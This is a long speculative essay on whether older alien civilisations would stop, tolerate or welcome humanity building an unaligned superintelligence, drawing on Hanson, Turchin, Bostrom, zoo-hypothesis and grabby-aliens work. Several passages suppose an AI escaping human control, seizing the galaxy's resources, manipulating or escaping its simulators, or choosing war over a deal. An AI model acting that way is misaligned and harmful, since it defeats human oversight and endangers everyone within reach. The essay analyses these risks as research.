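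Advanced civilisations could have remade the galaxy by now but haven't. Hanson infers that they have a rule against large visible changes, such as mass colonisation or taking planets apart, and probably a strong central government to enforce it. The government might have this rule because it cares about the environment, finds a compact civilisation easier to regulate, or wants to protect its own status.

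He then supposes that the aliens want us to obey the rule but are reluctant to kill, enslave or dominate us, since otherwise they would already have done so. They would prefer us to comply voluntarily. Social animals tend to copy those of higher status, so they let us glimpse their abilities, do us no harm and wait for us to see them as the top of our own hierarchy. If we work out the rule, we may adopt it ourselves.

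They don't explain the rule, because talking would invite questions. They are alien enough that many of us would hate some of the answers. If they declined to answer, we would guess what they were hiding and take offence at that. Silence is safer "except in dire emergencies". A distant government might also prefer a fixed policy of silence because it doesn't trust its local representatives to improvise and fears we might persuade them to break the rule themselves.

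Hanson claims only that this story isn't crazy, not that it is true. Each step is possible, but he chose the steps to fit the UFO reports, and much of the story is unnecessary if those reports have ordinary explanations. He also infers that the aliens are reluctant to harm us from the fact that they haven't, but we would see the same thing if they didn't exist. Vinding takes the general idea seriously but does not rank Hanson's specific explanations among the most plausible.

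Hanson's rule is about expansion, and his essay doesn't discuss an AI that escapes human control. But such an AI would break the rule more thoroughly than any human colony, and it would be unlikely to comply voluntarily. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has no reason to imitate the aliens. The aliens' method depends on influencing humans, so it would have to work before the AI was built, and getting us to emulate them might take generations. If it failed, building the AI could plausibly count as a dire emergency, and the aliens could then warn us openly or use the force they had been avoiding.

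### Devices that wait for a threshold

A civilisation that intends to act late would have to put something in place here long beforehand and leave it there. Turchin estimates that if aliens could arrive at any time in Earth's history, the chance that they would arrive this century is about 1 in 40 million. An expedition that set out only after noticing our computers would have to start from very close by.

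Turchin suggests that alien machines the size of a biological cell, able to imitate their surroundings, could be in every room without scientists noticing. They might act as "berserkers", a name he takes from Fred Saberhagen's novels, and attack when humanity crosses some threshold unknown to us. We can't learn much from having survived so far, because if we had already crossed the threshold, nobody would be here to discuss it.

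Turchin adds that a hidden alien AI would have to stop humans from creating a self-improving AI, to keep rivals from appearing in its territory. He comes close to saying directly that watchers would wait, but he doesn't show that AI would trigger their intervention rather than, say, the first starship. He also cites a theoretical analysis in which Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong found deadly probes unlikely, because we are still here and see no wars between probes.

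Turchin expects that human technology will eventually be able to find such devices, and the discovery might itself start a confrontation. A superintelligence would probably find them sooner than we would, so a watcher that relied on surprise would have a reason to act before the superintelligence started looking.

### Preventive and pre-emptive war

Human states face a similar choice when a rival is becoming dangerous. Theorists call an attack pre-emptive if the enemy is about to strike, and preventive if it might strike at some indefinite later date. Pre-emptive attacks are much easier to justify legally and ethically. Martin Cook, reviewing a book on the subject, traces the standard for pre-emption to the *Caroline* case, in which US secretary of state Daniel Webster required the threat to be extremely imminent and clear. Cook adds that the philosopher Michael Walzer wants to keep the permission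 narrow so that it doesn't lead to preventive wars. Tough's extraterrestrials, who harm others only when the threat is definite and immediate, follow almost the same rule.

It is less obvious why a real watcher would follow the rule against attacking on suspicion. One purpose of the rule is to keep peace among states that could all find grounds to fear one another. If each could attack on suspicion, each would have more reason to fear the others. Humans can't attack the watcher, so it has no need to reassure us. It would have this reason to wait only if several old civilisations were observing one another, because exterminating on suspicion would give the others grounds to fear it.

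A better reason for waiting is that distant threats often come to nothing. Ezekiel Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that pre-emption differs from prevention in the certainty of an unjustified violation of rights, and that nearness in time doesn't matter in itself. Humans rarely know what an enemy will do until shortly before it happens, so for us certainty and nearness usually go together. A watcher that had seen a thousand civilisations build AI might have known how our attempt would end before we had built a computer. On Vergara's account, it would then have had no moral reason to wait. The ethical case for late action is therefore strongest for an inexperienced watcher, but a civilisation that has policed its territory for a hundred million years should have plenty of experience.

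States can also have selfish reasons to wait. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model two states, one of which can invest in a nuclear weapons programme while the other watches its progress. Without a deal, the observer waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Because it sees that progress imperfectly, it sometimes attacks by mistake and sometimes fails to attack before the other state gets the weapon.

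The model supports the idea that patience can be rational without kindness towards the other side, but it only partly fits our case. States lose a lot in a war, so they have reason to find out whether they can avoid one. A watcher millions of years ahead of us would have much less to gain by waiting. It would probably also see our progress better than one state sees another's, and so make fewer mistakes. And if it were hidden, it couldn't offer us a deal, as states can with each other, without revealing itself.

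Researchers have begun to ask the same question about humans racing to build AI. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of such systems or deny them to rivals. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary that gives the research organisation RAND as its source, suggests that uncertainty could make the pressure to act early especially strong, but could also deter leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or close the danger is. A watcher that risked little by attacking would feel the pressure more than the deterrent. Most human reasons for restraint concern the harm a war would do to the attacker. The reasons that apply best to such a watcher are doubt about whether an attack is necessary and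 concern for those it would kill.

### Steering research unseen

A watcher with those concerns might still not have to wait, because it could act early without attacking anyone. Tough describes extraterrestrials who secretly reduce our dangers over time. They might disable each nuclear weapon when it is installed, divert an asteroid before astronomers notice it, or make our experiments with one particularly deadly biological agent always fail. They might also influence the beliefs or decisions of important people. The same methods could delay AI research, for example by making a promising design fail to train properly or a researcher lose interest in the right idea.

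This is a serious objection because it removes several reasons for waiting. Nobody dies, the watcher stays hidden and avoids a fight with a superintelligence, and if the interference takes little effort, it hardly matters that most civilisations would have failed anyway.

Steering would probably be harder to keep up than Tough's examples suggest. There are perhaps far more ways to build an AI than a nuclear weapon, and thousands of people in different countries are trying them. Researchers whose experiments kept failing for no apparent reason would investigate, and the watcher would have to sabotage the investigation too. The steering would also have to continue for as long as humans had computers. Influencing people's minds might be easier, but a watcher reluctant to dominate us might regard that as domination.

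The information motive holds up best against the objection. If somebody steered a civilisation's research for decades, it would no longer show what civilisations do by themselves, and the steering would spoil the late stage that Vinding's probes most want to observe. A watcher that cared mainly about our welfare, or its own safety, would not have this reason to hold back.

Tough expects extraterrestrials to prefer gradual help when they can't handle a future danger easily and with few resources at the last moment. By that reasoning, a watcher that leaves AI research alone must either have other reasons for staying out or be very confident that it can stop the AI once it is built.

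## The case that they would let it happen or welcome it

An advanced civilisation watching us might stay out of our AI research because it doesn't mind the result, or because it hopes we succeed. Bostrom (2024) makes the fullest argument for this in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He asks what the most powerful beings in existence might want from a young civilisation close to superintelligence, and concludes that they may want it to go ahead. The manuscript is a draft in bullet points, and he hedges most of them.

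### The cosmic host

Bostrom defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose "preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale", by which he means all of existence, including any other universes. Its members might be galaxy-sized civilisations, superintelligences, beings who run our world as a computer simulation, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several separate ways. For example, if the universe is infinite, it should contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, and if we live in a simulation, somebody must be running it. But he thinks it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any other advanced civilisations.

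Many members of the host would therefore be too far away to stop us, but Bostrom thinks they could still have some influence here. If an AI on Earth cares about what happens in distant places that the host controls, the host can make what happens there depend on how it expects the AI to behave. An AI that works this out has a reason to behave as the host would like, even if they never communicate. Members of the host might also reach agreements with each other this way. Bostrom calls the resulting rules cosmic norms and argues that we have reason to respect them.

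### Why the host might want us to go ahead

Humans are hard to influence in this way. We don't know what the norms are, we have little motivation to follow them, and we can do almost nothing beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms, understand the reasons for keeping them, and act on them across this region of space. A host that cares about the region but can't reach it may therefore want us to build a superintelligence, as long as it expects the region to be better with one than without.

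Whether the host would welcome an unaligned AI depends on the AI's character. An AI that fully shared the host's aims would carry little risk, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host wanted it gone. An AI with its own aims could still be a good trading partner and help to keep order if it was cooperative. Bostrom thinks the host may not want a quarrelsome AI.

This argument does not depend on what humans intended. An AI with goals its makers never wanted could still get on well with the host, and one that obeyed us perfectly could treat the host terribly if that is how we behaved. Bostrom's argument casts most doubt on an assumption that the case for intervention tends to rest on, that an AI that is bad for its makers is bad for everybody.

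But the argument is much weaker for a watcher in the solar system, which has its own machines here and doesn't need an agent as a distant host would. It would have only the lesser reasons to welcome our AI, such as trade, and a civilisation millions of years ahead of us may not find much to buy. The strongest reason therefore applies mostly to civilisations that couldn't have stopped our AI.

Bostrom also thinks the host would care little about lost time in itself, because a century is negligible in astronomical terms. It would worry more that a delay could become permanent. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer about a year ahead of its rivals discovers how to build superintelligence and voluntarily stops to check its safety measures. This pause limits itself, because the rivals eventually catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running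 advanced AI, shortly before superintelligence becomes possible. This pause is more likely to last, because opinion may harden and the enforcement agencies may grow stronger during those six months. He allows that a slower approach could sometimes be the surer one, for example if a race would end in a war that destroyed everything.

An alien intervention that permanently removed our ability to build AI would be the extreme case of such a ban. A host that wanted a superintelligence here would object to that, but it might not object to a watcher that corrected the AI's goals and let the project continue. Bostrom thinks the host may even prefer that we solve alignment first, if waiting adds little risk that we never build the superintelligence and the result is friendly enough to the host.

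### Modest AIs and greedy ones

How cooperative a new AI is probably matters more to the host than what the AI wants. Bostrom thinks its cooperativeness depends partly on how it makes decisions and partly on whether its goals are "resource-satiable", meaning that a limited amount of resources would mostly satisfy them. Human values seem resource-satiable. We would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, although both options give one galaxy on average, so the first galaxy must be worth far more to us than each of the other 99. A machine that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two options, and it would gamble if the prize rose to 101 galaxies.

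Neighbours would care how a new AI values extra resources, because this can determine whether it accepts a deal or goes to war. If an older power offers the AI 1% of the galaxy, the AI might believe that fighting instead would give it a 5% chance of winning the whole galaxy and a 95% chance of getting nothing. A paperclip maximiser would fight, because an expected 5% is more than a certain 1%. An AI whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its share would accept, because accepting gives it √0.01 = 0.1 and fighting gives it 0.05 × √1 = 0.05. The older power can therefore live with the second AI by giving up only 1% of the galaxy, whatever the AI does with that share.

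Bostrom doesn't claim to know which kind of AI humans would build, so his conclusions are conditional. If failed alignment is more likely to produce resource-hungry AIs, the host might prefer that we solve alignment. The exception is a host made up mostly of AIs that came from failed alignment. If such failures generally lead to the same goal, the host may well want us to fail too, even if that goal is greedy, because the new AI would pursue the host's own goal. If failures can lead to several competing greedy goals, the new AI could easily be a rival, and the host may again prefer that we succeed.

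There is no evidence that alignment failures converge on one goal across civilisations. Bostrom says only that we understand the mechanisms too poorly to rule it out. Even a shared goal might not make two AIs allies. It would for paperclip maximisers, because each wants more paperclips no matter who makes them. But if every AI in the host wants high reward for itself, another machine that wants high reward for *itself* is no use to them. They would rather we built one that wanted them to have high reward. This restriction is important because a machine that cares only about a number in its own memory is a standard example of how alignment could go wrong.

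More likely, advanced civilisations would welcome an unaligned AI because its goals happened to be modest. Bostrom points out that it may be easier to give a superintelligence goals that limited resources can satisfy than to align it fully with what humans want. A civilisation that judged AIs by how many resources their goals required might allow one that we would regard as a disaster.

### The assumptions behind the host

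One critic of the manuscript lists its assumptions in order, each depending on those before it. First, the members of the host must be rational in some sense we would recognise. At least some of them must be able to coordinate over enormous distances and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give humans moral or prudential reasons to comply. Finally, a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences.

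Whether a host would intervene doesn't depend on every step of Bostrom's argument. A power that wants a superintelligence here will let us build it whether or not its wishes have any moral authority over us. But the argument does need the last step, that an AI could work out the host's norms. An AI that couldn't would not act on them, and the host would lose its main reason for wanting one. The critic doubts that reasoning alone could establish even that a host exists. Like us, a new AI on Earth would start with no evidence about aliens.

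The critic also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because several parties expect one another to keep it, and restrain themselves or retaliate accordingly. One party dominates the others if it can impose a rule on them with almost no effort. A single power in control of this region, like the one in Barlow's model, would dominate us, so we would have to predict its behaviour from its preferences rather than from cosmic norms. It would also have less use for a cooperative newcomer, because it could force an uncooperative one to behave. It would therefore have less reason either to welcome our AI or to fear it.

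### When the older civilisation is an AI

A host could plausibly be made of AIs. One commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* asked whether aliens more advanced than us wouldn't either have aligned AI or be AI themselves. Alex De Visscher's *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* tries to quantify this with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation, the chance that life arises and how long a civilisation lasts.

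Most of these factors are unknown, so De Visscher drew values for them at random from wide ranges, 100,000 times. AIs needed an extra step to arise, because a biological species has to build them first, but they lasted longer, with a median of a million years compared with a thousand for biological civilisations. AIs dominated the Milky Way in 48% of cases, biological civilisations dominated in 16%, and the galaxy had neither in the other 36%. AI's lead is partly due to De Visscher counting any galaxy with an AI as dominated by AI, however many biological civilisations it also contained, on the assumption that AIs spread much faster. The median numbers of AIs and biological civilisations were close, at about 0.7 and 0.5. When De Visscher made the origin of life extremely improbable, the galaxy was empty about 95% of the time.

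De Visscher then imagines an AI that wants to survive and become more intelligent. It would see biological life as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it. If it met another AI, each would try to absorb the other's intelligence, and they would merge. So it might wait for humans to build an AI with new algorithms. Merging would also remove the problem of dissenters, since a network of merged AIs would have no rogue members.

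This is a better reason to let us finish the machine than to let it spread, because an outside AI that wanted the algorithms could copy them from our data centres and then shut the machine down. That would be late intervention with an extra motive. The merger argument also leaves out the AIs' goals. A paperclip maximiser that merged with an AI that wanted something else would have to settle for fewer paperclips, so it would probably agree only if it expected to get even fewer by refusing. Two AIs with different goals have no natural sympathy for each other, and they may want to use the same matter.

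### The zoo hypothesis and respect for autonomy

A watcher might also disapprove of our AI but have a rule against interfering. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that extraterrestrials have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence: Where Is Everybody?* (1985), he discussed a motive, quoting Kuiper and Morris's argument that full contact with a superior civilisation would abort our development. We would have nothing left to discover, because our teachers would already know almost everything. Ball said he would rather do research than always be a pupil.

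In other versions, the isolation ends when we reach some milestone. Baum and colleagues mention sustainable development and international unity as possibilities. Surviving the invention of superintelligence would be an obvious addition, and if the watchers meant it as a test, they would have to let us fail.

Bostrom uses an example to explain how someone could care about our choices without controlling them. Two parents hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees it, but they might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping the child chooses the farm. A host with power over us might hold back for the same reason.

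The example involves a choice, but an unaligned AI would be an accident, so a watcher that stopped it would not be overruling its makers' wishes. Parents who refused to use the serum would still pull the child away from the farm machinery. Respect for autonomy protects at most the decision to take the risk, and most humans have had no part in that decision. We could also waive that protection. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (De Magalhães, 2015) suggests broadcasting an invitation to any watchers on ordinary radio and television, telling them that our civilisation may need help to survive. If they keep away only because they respect our wishes, such a request should matter to them.

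A rule against interfering also runs into the problem of dissenters, and Crawford sees no reason why many civilisations would all follow the same rules. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, examined the problem with a simulation. He scattered civilisations at random around a ring of the galaxy, roughly 20,000 to 33,000 light-years from its centre, and gave each a time of arrival and a lifetime. A civilisation joined a group if a signal from the group's founder could have reached it before it arose, so that it grew up under the founder's influence. For a founder at distance d that arose a time Δt earlier, this means

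c × Δt > d

where c is the speed of light. The founder's lifetime also had to leave a period in which the two could communicate.

Most runs of Forgan's model produced several groups of civilisations. With 500 civilisations, a single galactic club formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. It formed more easily if they all arose at around the same time, which Forgan thinks unlikely. One ancient, long-lived civilisation was not enough to unite the galaxy, which conflicts with an earlier model by Hair that suggested the first civilisation could set the rules for all the others. Forgan's model is a toy model, and he allows that one group might later impose its rules by force, or that Earth might lie in a region where everyone happens to favour non-contact.

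### Whether the rule would survive a threat to others

The zoo hypothesis usually concerns a species that can harm only itself. An AI that could consume the galaxy gives every group within reach a reason to break the rule against interference. Forgan suggests that even a group that took its treaties on contact seriously might abandon them under strong environmental pressure, and the approach of such an AI would surely be such a pressure.

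Lawyers have tried to write rules for relations between intelligent species that give some idea of what a defensible policy of non-interference would contain. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, describes eleven rules that the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan based on Kant's principle that we should act only in ways that everyone could adopt. Fasan ranks them by importance and puts self-determination fourth, ahead of the duty to avoid harming other races and the right of self-defence. Read literally, this ranking would let us build whatever we like, even if it endangered our neighbours. But the second rule releases a race from any obligation that would amount to suicide, so a civilisation watching us could ignore our self-determination if its own survival were at stake.

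Fasan's rules give less support for intervening if the watcher is safe and only others are in danger. Every race may defend itself, but no rule mentions defending a third party, and helping another race is an ethical principle, not a legal duty. A watcher that followed the rules strictly might conclude that it had to let the AI's future victims deal with it themselves. Strong civilisations could defend themselves, but one at our stage could not.

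The AI itself would probably have no claim to protection. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) explains that Fasan's rules cover only beings with consciousness, free will and empathy. A paperclip maximiser lacks at least empathy. Freitas also collects dozens of other people's rules, several of which call for restraint but allow self-defence. In 1965, Seara Vázquez wrote that humans could conquer an alien people who had become an imminent threat, but only as far as necessary to remove the danger, and without trying to exterminate them. Unconditional rules are rarer. One is the non-interference directive in *Star Trek*, and the space lawyer Andrew Haley came close to another when he wrote that it would be better to destroy mankind than to violate metalaw. The collection suggests that people who think carefully about non-interference tend to add an exception for danger, but it is poor evidence about aliens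 because all the rules were written by humans.

### Simulators

If we live in a simulation, an unaligned AI may not threaten anyone outside it. It could turn the whole simulated galaxy into paperclips without touching anything the simulators own, unless it manipulated them or escaped. Their only reasons to stop it would be concern for us or any other minds in the simulation, and whatever purpose the simulation has.

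That purpose might require them not to interfere, as Bostrom points out. Miller and Turchin suggest in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* that we might be in a simulation designed to see how the arrival of superintelligence turns out. If so, preventing the AI would ruin the experiment. Bostrom also mentions the possibility of a simulation that runs only until somebody builds superintelligence, in which case each year of delay could require more computation.

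Simulators are therefore the most plausible example of a power that could stop an unaligned AI and chooses not to. This case is also the hardest to assess, because we know nothing about their purposes, and a simulation meant to study something other than AI could just as well exclude it.

### Indifference

Ball's 1985 paper lists ten possible answers to the question of where everybody is. The fifth is that extraterrestrials know about us and don't care: "We pose no threat, and we have nothing they want." Ball thought this answer likely but very unpopular, because we like to feel important. He also argued that if extraterrestrials could easily destroy us and haven't, then either we are worth more to them alive, or we aren't doing much harm to whatever they are doing.

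Humans have barely left their planet, so they have given other civilisations little reason to take an interest in them. An AI that tries to acquire as much matter as it can may be different, and a civilisation that ignored us for a million years could still take an interest in what we built. But if technology has no ceiling, the civilisation could safely let the AI take the Earth and stop it only when it reached something the civilisation valued.

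Complete indifference is harder to believe. A civilisation that far ahead would have reason enough to act if it had even a slight preference for keeping the nearby stars as they are. The AI would be safe from intervention only if every civilisation able to stop it lacked that preference. The civilisations most likely to lack it are those whose interests all lie elsewhere, and many of those may be too far away to intervene anyway.

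## The case that nobody is close enough to act

If no older civilisation is within reach of Earth, it makes no difference whether one would stop our AI, wait or welcome it. Civilisations could be so rare that the nearest is in another galaxy, but nobody can yet check that claim about biology. They could also be fairly common and still too far away to have heard of us in time, an explanation that relies on little more than the speed of light.

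### Rare life and missed signals

The simplest answer to the Fermi paradox is that we are alone in the galaxy. Mills and colleagues credit the most forceful version to Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's book *Rare Earth* (2000). On this view, Earth is the only planet in the Milky Way with anything like animals, because planets like ours are very unusual and animal-like life is very unlikely to evolve.

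Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years, which might suggest that it starts easily. The physicist Brandon Carter objected in 1983 that we could only find ourselves on a planet where life had started, so its presence here tells us nothing about how often it starts elsewhere. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) sets out a recent challenge to Carter by Whitmire, who thinks we should ask how probable each theory would have made life on Earth before anyone knew it existed. Life here would have been more probable if life starts easily, so our existence supports that theory. But Earth may not be the right planet to ask about, because if it had stayed barren, any observers would be on some other planet and would ask the same question about that one.

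We could be out of contact with other civilisations even if life isn't rare. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models planets that move at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which they can send and receive signals. It then estimates the probability that a signal would have reached us in the roughly 65 years we have been able to detect one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability is below 42%, even if habitable planets are common. It falls below 6% if life elsewhere takes about as long to develop technology as it did here. This is a good explanation of the silence, but the model doesn't include travel, so it doesn't explain why nobody came here in the billions of years before we had radio.

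### Why humans look early

The most detailed argument that others are far away begins with a puzzle about when we appeared. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, follow Carter in supposing that evolution had to get through several "hard steps" to produce us. The origin of life and the origin of complex cells are popular candidates. Each hard step would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, so a planet completes them all only by luck. With n hard steps, the chance P of having finished by time T grows as

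P ∝ T^n

Doubling the time doubles the chance if there is one hard step, but multiplies it by 64 if there are six. Cancer researchers use the same model because a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. On the few planets that succeed, the hard steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 stretches of equal average length, including the time left after the last step. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. That remaining time suggests 3.9 steps (5.4/1.1 − 1). Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

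About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If their planets stay habitable, life there has far longer to get through the hard steps, so most civilisations should arise on them in the distant future. With six hard steps, humans are among the first 11% of civilisations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, and among the first 1% if some stay habitable for over a trillion years.

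Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilisations, which expand fast and let nobody else arise in their territory, will soon fill the universe, then any civilisation that arises in empty space has to do so early, which makes our date quite ordinary.

### The grabby aliens model

The model has three parameters, including the power n, which comes from the number of hard steps, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear. To estimate this rate, Hanson and colleagues assume that humans have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our date is typical for the start of such a civilisation. The universe's current age of 13.8 billion years then fixes the rate to within about a factor of two.

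The remaining parameter is the speed of expansion, v, which they estimate from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations in the sky. After t years, an expanding civilisation's ships have filled a sphere of radius vt and its light a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, which gives the formula already used for hidden expansion, the share of places that can see the civilisation but have not yet been reached by it:

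1 − (v/c)³

This ignores the expansion of the universe. The share falls from 87.5% at half the speed of light to 27%, the figure given earlier, at 0.9 times the speed of light. A comment under *Hidden universal expansion* omits the "1 −" from the formula, though its percentages are nearly right. If grabby civilisations were slow, we would probably see at least one, and it would usually look much larger than the full moon. If they are fast, they have already taken the planets of almost everyone in a position to see them. Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

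On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe by volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies the model uses, a sphere containing that many would have a radius of roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review that draws on earlier work by S. Jay Olson, also estimates that such civilisations are on the order of a billion light-years away.

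Our descendants would meet another expanding civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of meetings come between 490 million and 2.2 billion years after a civilisation starts expanding, and 1% come within 19 million years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the middle half come between 190 and 880 million years.

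Quieter civilisations could be closer, but the model limits their number too, because grabby civilisations presumably start out quiet. At the middle estimate of n, we should expect even one other civilisation in our galaxy's entire past only if fewer than one in 10,000 ever becomes grabby. If one in a hundred does, the expected number is about 0.01. In his UFO essay, Hanson avoids this limit by supposing that the patient watcher is a sibling civilisation that shares our origin, so that one lucky accident produces two civilisations in the same galaxy.

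### Doubts about the model

Critics question whether humans are early. The claim that they are depends heavily on planets around red dwarfs being habitable, because these stars, the smallest and longest-lived kind, make up about three-quarters of all stars. The astronomer David Kipping thinks these planets may not be habitable, since many of them face flares from their star or always keep the same side towards it. Hanson answers in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that ocean-covered planets are common and would avoid most of these problems.

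Even a habitable red dwarf planet might not have much of an advantage over Earth. A comment under Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* quotes a formula of Hanson's in which the chance of completing the hard steps depends on both the time available and the amount of living activity. Under that formula, a planet with ten times as much time as Earth but a tenth of the activity would do no better.

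Cook himself objects that our early date may simply be evidence about the number of hard steps. He imagines equal numbers of planets that last 5 billion years and 100 billion years. If there were many hard steps, nearly all civilisations would arise on the long-lived planets. Since we arose on a short-lived one, there are probably few hard steps, and no deadline is needed to explain our early date. In *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson accepts that few hard steps or short-lived planets would also explain our date. He replies that Cook's starting assumptions favour both explanations, and that other evidence from Earth's history points to more steps.

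The puzzle also depends on treating ourselves as a random draw from all civilisations that will ever exist, including any that arise trillions of years from now. Anyone who sees no reason to count those later civilisations has much less to explain.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills and colleagues raise a more basic objection, suggesting that there may be no hard steps. In their view, complex cells, animals and humans could each evolve only once Earth's surface had changed enough to support them. We arrived late in Earth's habitable life because the planet took that long to become suitable, not because evolution needed several strokes of luck. They concede that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the hard-steps model predicts, and they don't claim to have refuted that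 model. If they are right, civilisations should be more common than Hanson and colleagues think, and the nearest could be much closer.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, argues that criticism of the hard-steps assumption has weakened the grabby model, and offers a simpler model without it. Its only parameters are the rate at which galaxies launch something that spreads and makes the places it takes uninhabitable, the speed at which it spreads, and the earliest date a launch could happen. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched anything. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

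This supports the view that aggressive expanders are very rare, but less strongly than it appears to from the numbers. We could not have evolved in a region that expanders had made uninhabitable, so we would find ourselves in an empty one however much of the rest of the universe they had filled. Kipping discusses this selection effect and concludes that the strength of the evidence depends on which theory of anthropic reasoning one accepts, which philosophers have not settled.

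We can learn little from either model about a civilisation that hides. Hanson and colleagues rule out the zoo hypothesis by assuming that anyone born inside grabby territory would notice. Ivliev keeps the model's limits on how densely expanding civilisations can be packed but drops the assumption that we would see them. So the case that our neighbours are distant is fairly good for loud civilisations but much weaker for Vinding's quiet expansionists, which are the ones that might be watching us.

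### How far the news has travelled

Suppose that the galaxy does contain other civilisations. They can't respond to us until they know we are here. Guglielmo Marconi sent the first radio message in 1895, according to Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*. Counting from about 1906, to leave some time for the technology to spread, radio has been leaving Earth for 120 years. A signal has to go out and a response has to come back. If the response travels at speed v, it can be here by now only from a distance d, in light-years, of at most

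d = 120 / (1 + c/v)

The density of stars near the Sun, which Spahn and Teufl put at 0.14 per cubic parsec, shows how few could have answered.

| Speed of the response | Farthest starting point | Stars within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 60 light-years | about 3,700 |
| 20% of the speed of light | 20 light-years | about 140 |
| 10% | 11 light-years | about 20 |
| 1% | 1.2 light-years | none but the Sun |

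The galaxy has around 100 billion stars, so even a response at the speed of light could have come from only one in 27 million of them. The date from which we count our radio signals makes little difference. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (Wandel, 2022) counts from the 1930s, when broadcasts first got through the upper atmosphere, and puts the limit for a response at 50 light-years. *Intelligent Responses to Our Technological Signals* (Siraj and Loeb, 2021) counts 132 years of radio and puts the limit at 66 light-years.

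If 10,000 civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, the chance that one is within 50 light-years would be about 1 in 400, by Wandel's formula. The chance that one is close enough to have heard us and for its probe to have reached us by now, at a tenth of the speed of light, would be about 1 in 12,000.

Those neighbours would also need good receivers. Sheikh and colleagues calculate how far away telescopes like our own could detect Earth's signals. Those telescopes could detect the combined signal of our mobile phone networks from 4 light-years away, roughly the distance of the nearest star, and our transmissions to spacecraft from 65 light-years. They could detect planetary radar, which astronomers use to study asteroids and planets, from 12,000 light-years, but only in bursts and only along the beam, and no pulse has yet had time to travel that far.

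Radio from the early twentieth century shows that somebody on Earth has transmitters, but not that they might build a superintelligence. Light from the early 2020s has travelled only a few light-years, and anyone who reacted to it would have to cover the same distance to reach us. No star except the Sun is close enough for both trips to have finished by now. A civilisation 1,000 light-years away now sees Earth as it was in the 1020s and won't see the 2020s for another thousand years.

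### A watcher would have to be here already

So any intervention before or soon after we build a superintelligence has to come from something already in or very near the solar system, which its makers must have sent before Earth had radio. Siraj and Loeb draw a similar conclusion about contact in general. They estimate that even if every civilisation that heard us replied, we should expect to wait about 2,600 years after our first signals for a radio answer from an Earth-like planet around a Sun-like star, and about 8,100 years for a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. Anyone who contacted us sooner would probably have set out without knowing that we had technology.

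Older signs of human activity could extend these limits somewhat. Sheikh and colleagues mention that farming may have changed the carbon dioxide and methane in Earth's air from 6,000 or 7,000 years ago. A civilisation that noticed this and travelled here at a tenth of the speed of light could have arrived by now from about 550 light-years away. But researchers still debate how much of the change farming caused, even with evidence from Earth, so an observer near another star would have had trouble recognising it as a sign of farming.

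Life itself has been visible for much longer. In 300 million years, a probe at 1% of the speed of light could travel three million light-years, about thirty times the width of the galaxy. Light delay therefore doesn't rule out a watcher that came because of Earth's plants and microbes, but it's unclear whether any civilisation would make the trip for them.

Wandel thinks that if life is common, a civilisation wouldn't send a probe to Earth just because it has life. With limited resources and millions of planets with life to choose from, many of them closer than Earth, it would save its probes for those with signs of technology. Earth's life may also be hard to notice. Spahn and Teufl think that methods like ours could detect it from every direction only within tens of light-years. Farther away, observers would have to rely on the usual method, which works only if they see Earth pass in front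 of the Sun. But stars drift past one another, and over hundreds of millions of years a great many would have come within tens of light-years of Earth.

If life is rare, Earth would stand out and be worth a probe, but there would be fewer civilisations to send one. A watcher is most likely if civilisations are common enough for one to have arisen nearby, but living planets are rare enough for each to be interesting.

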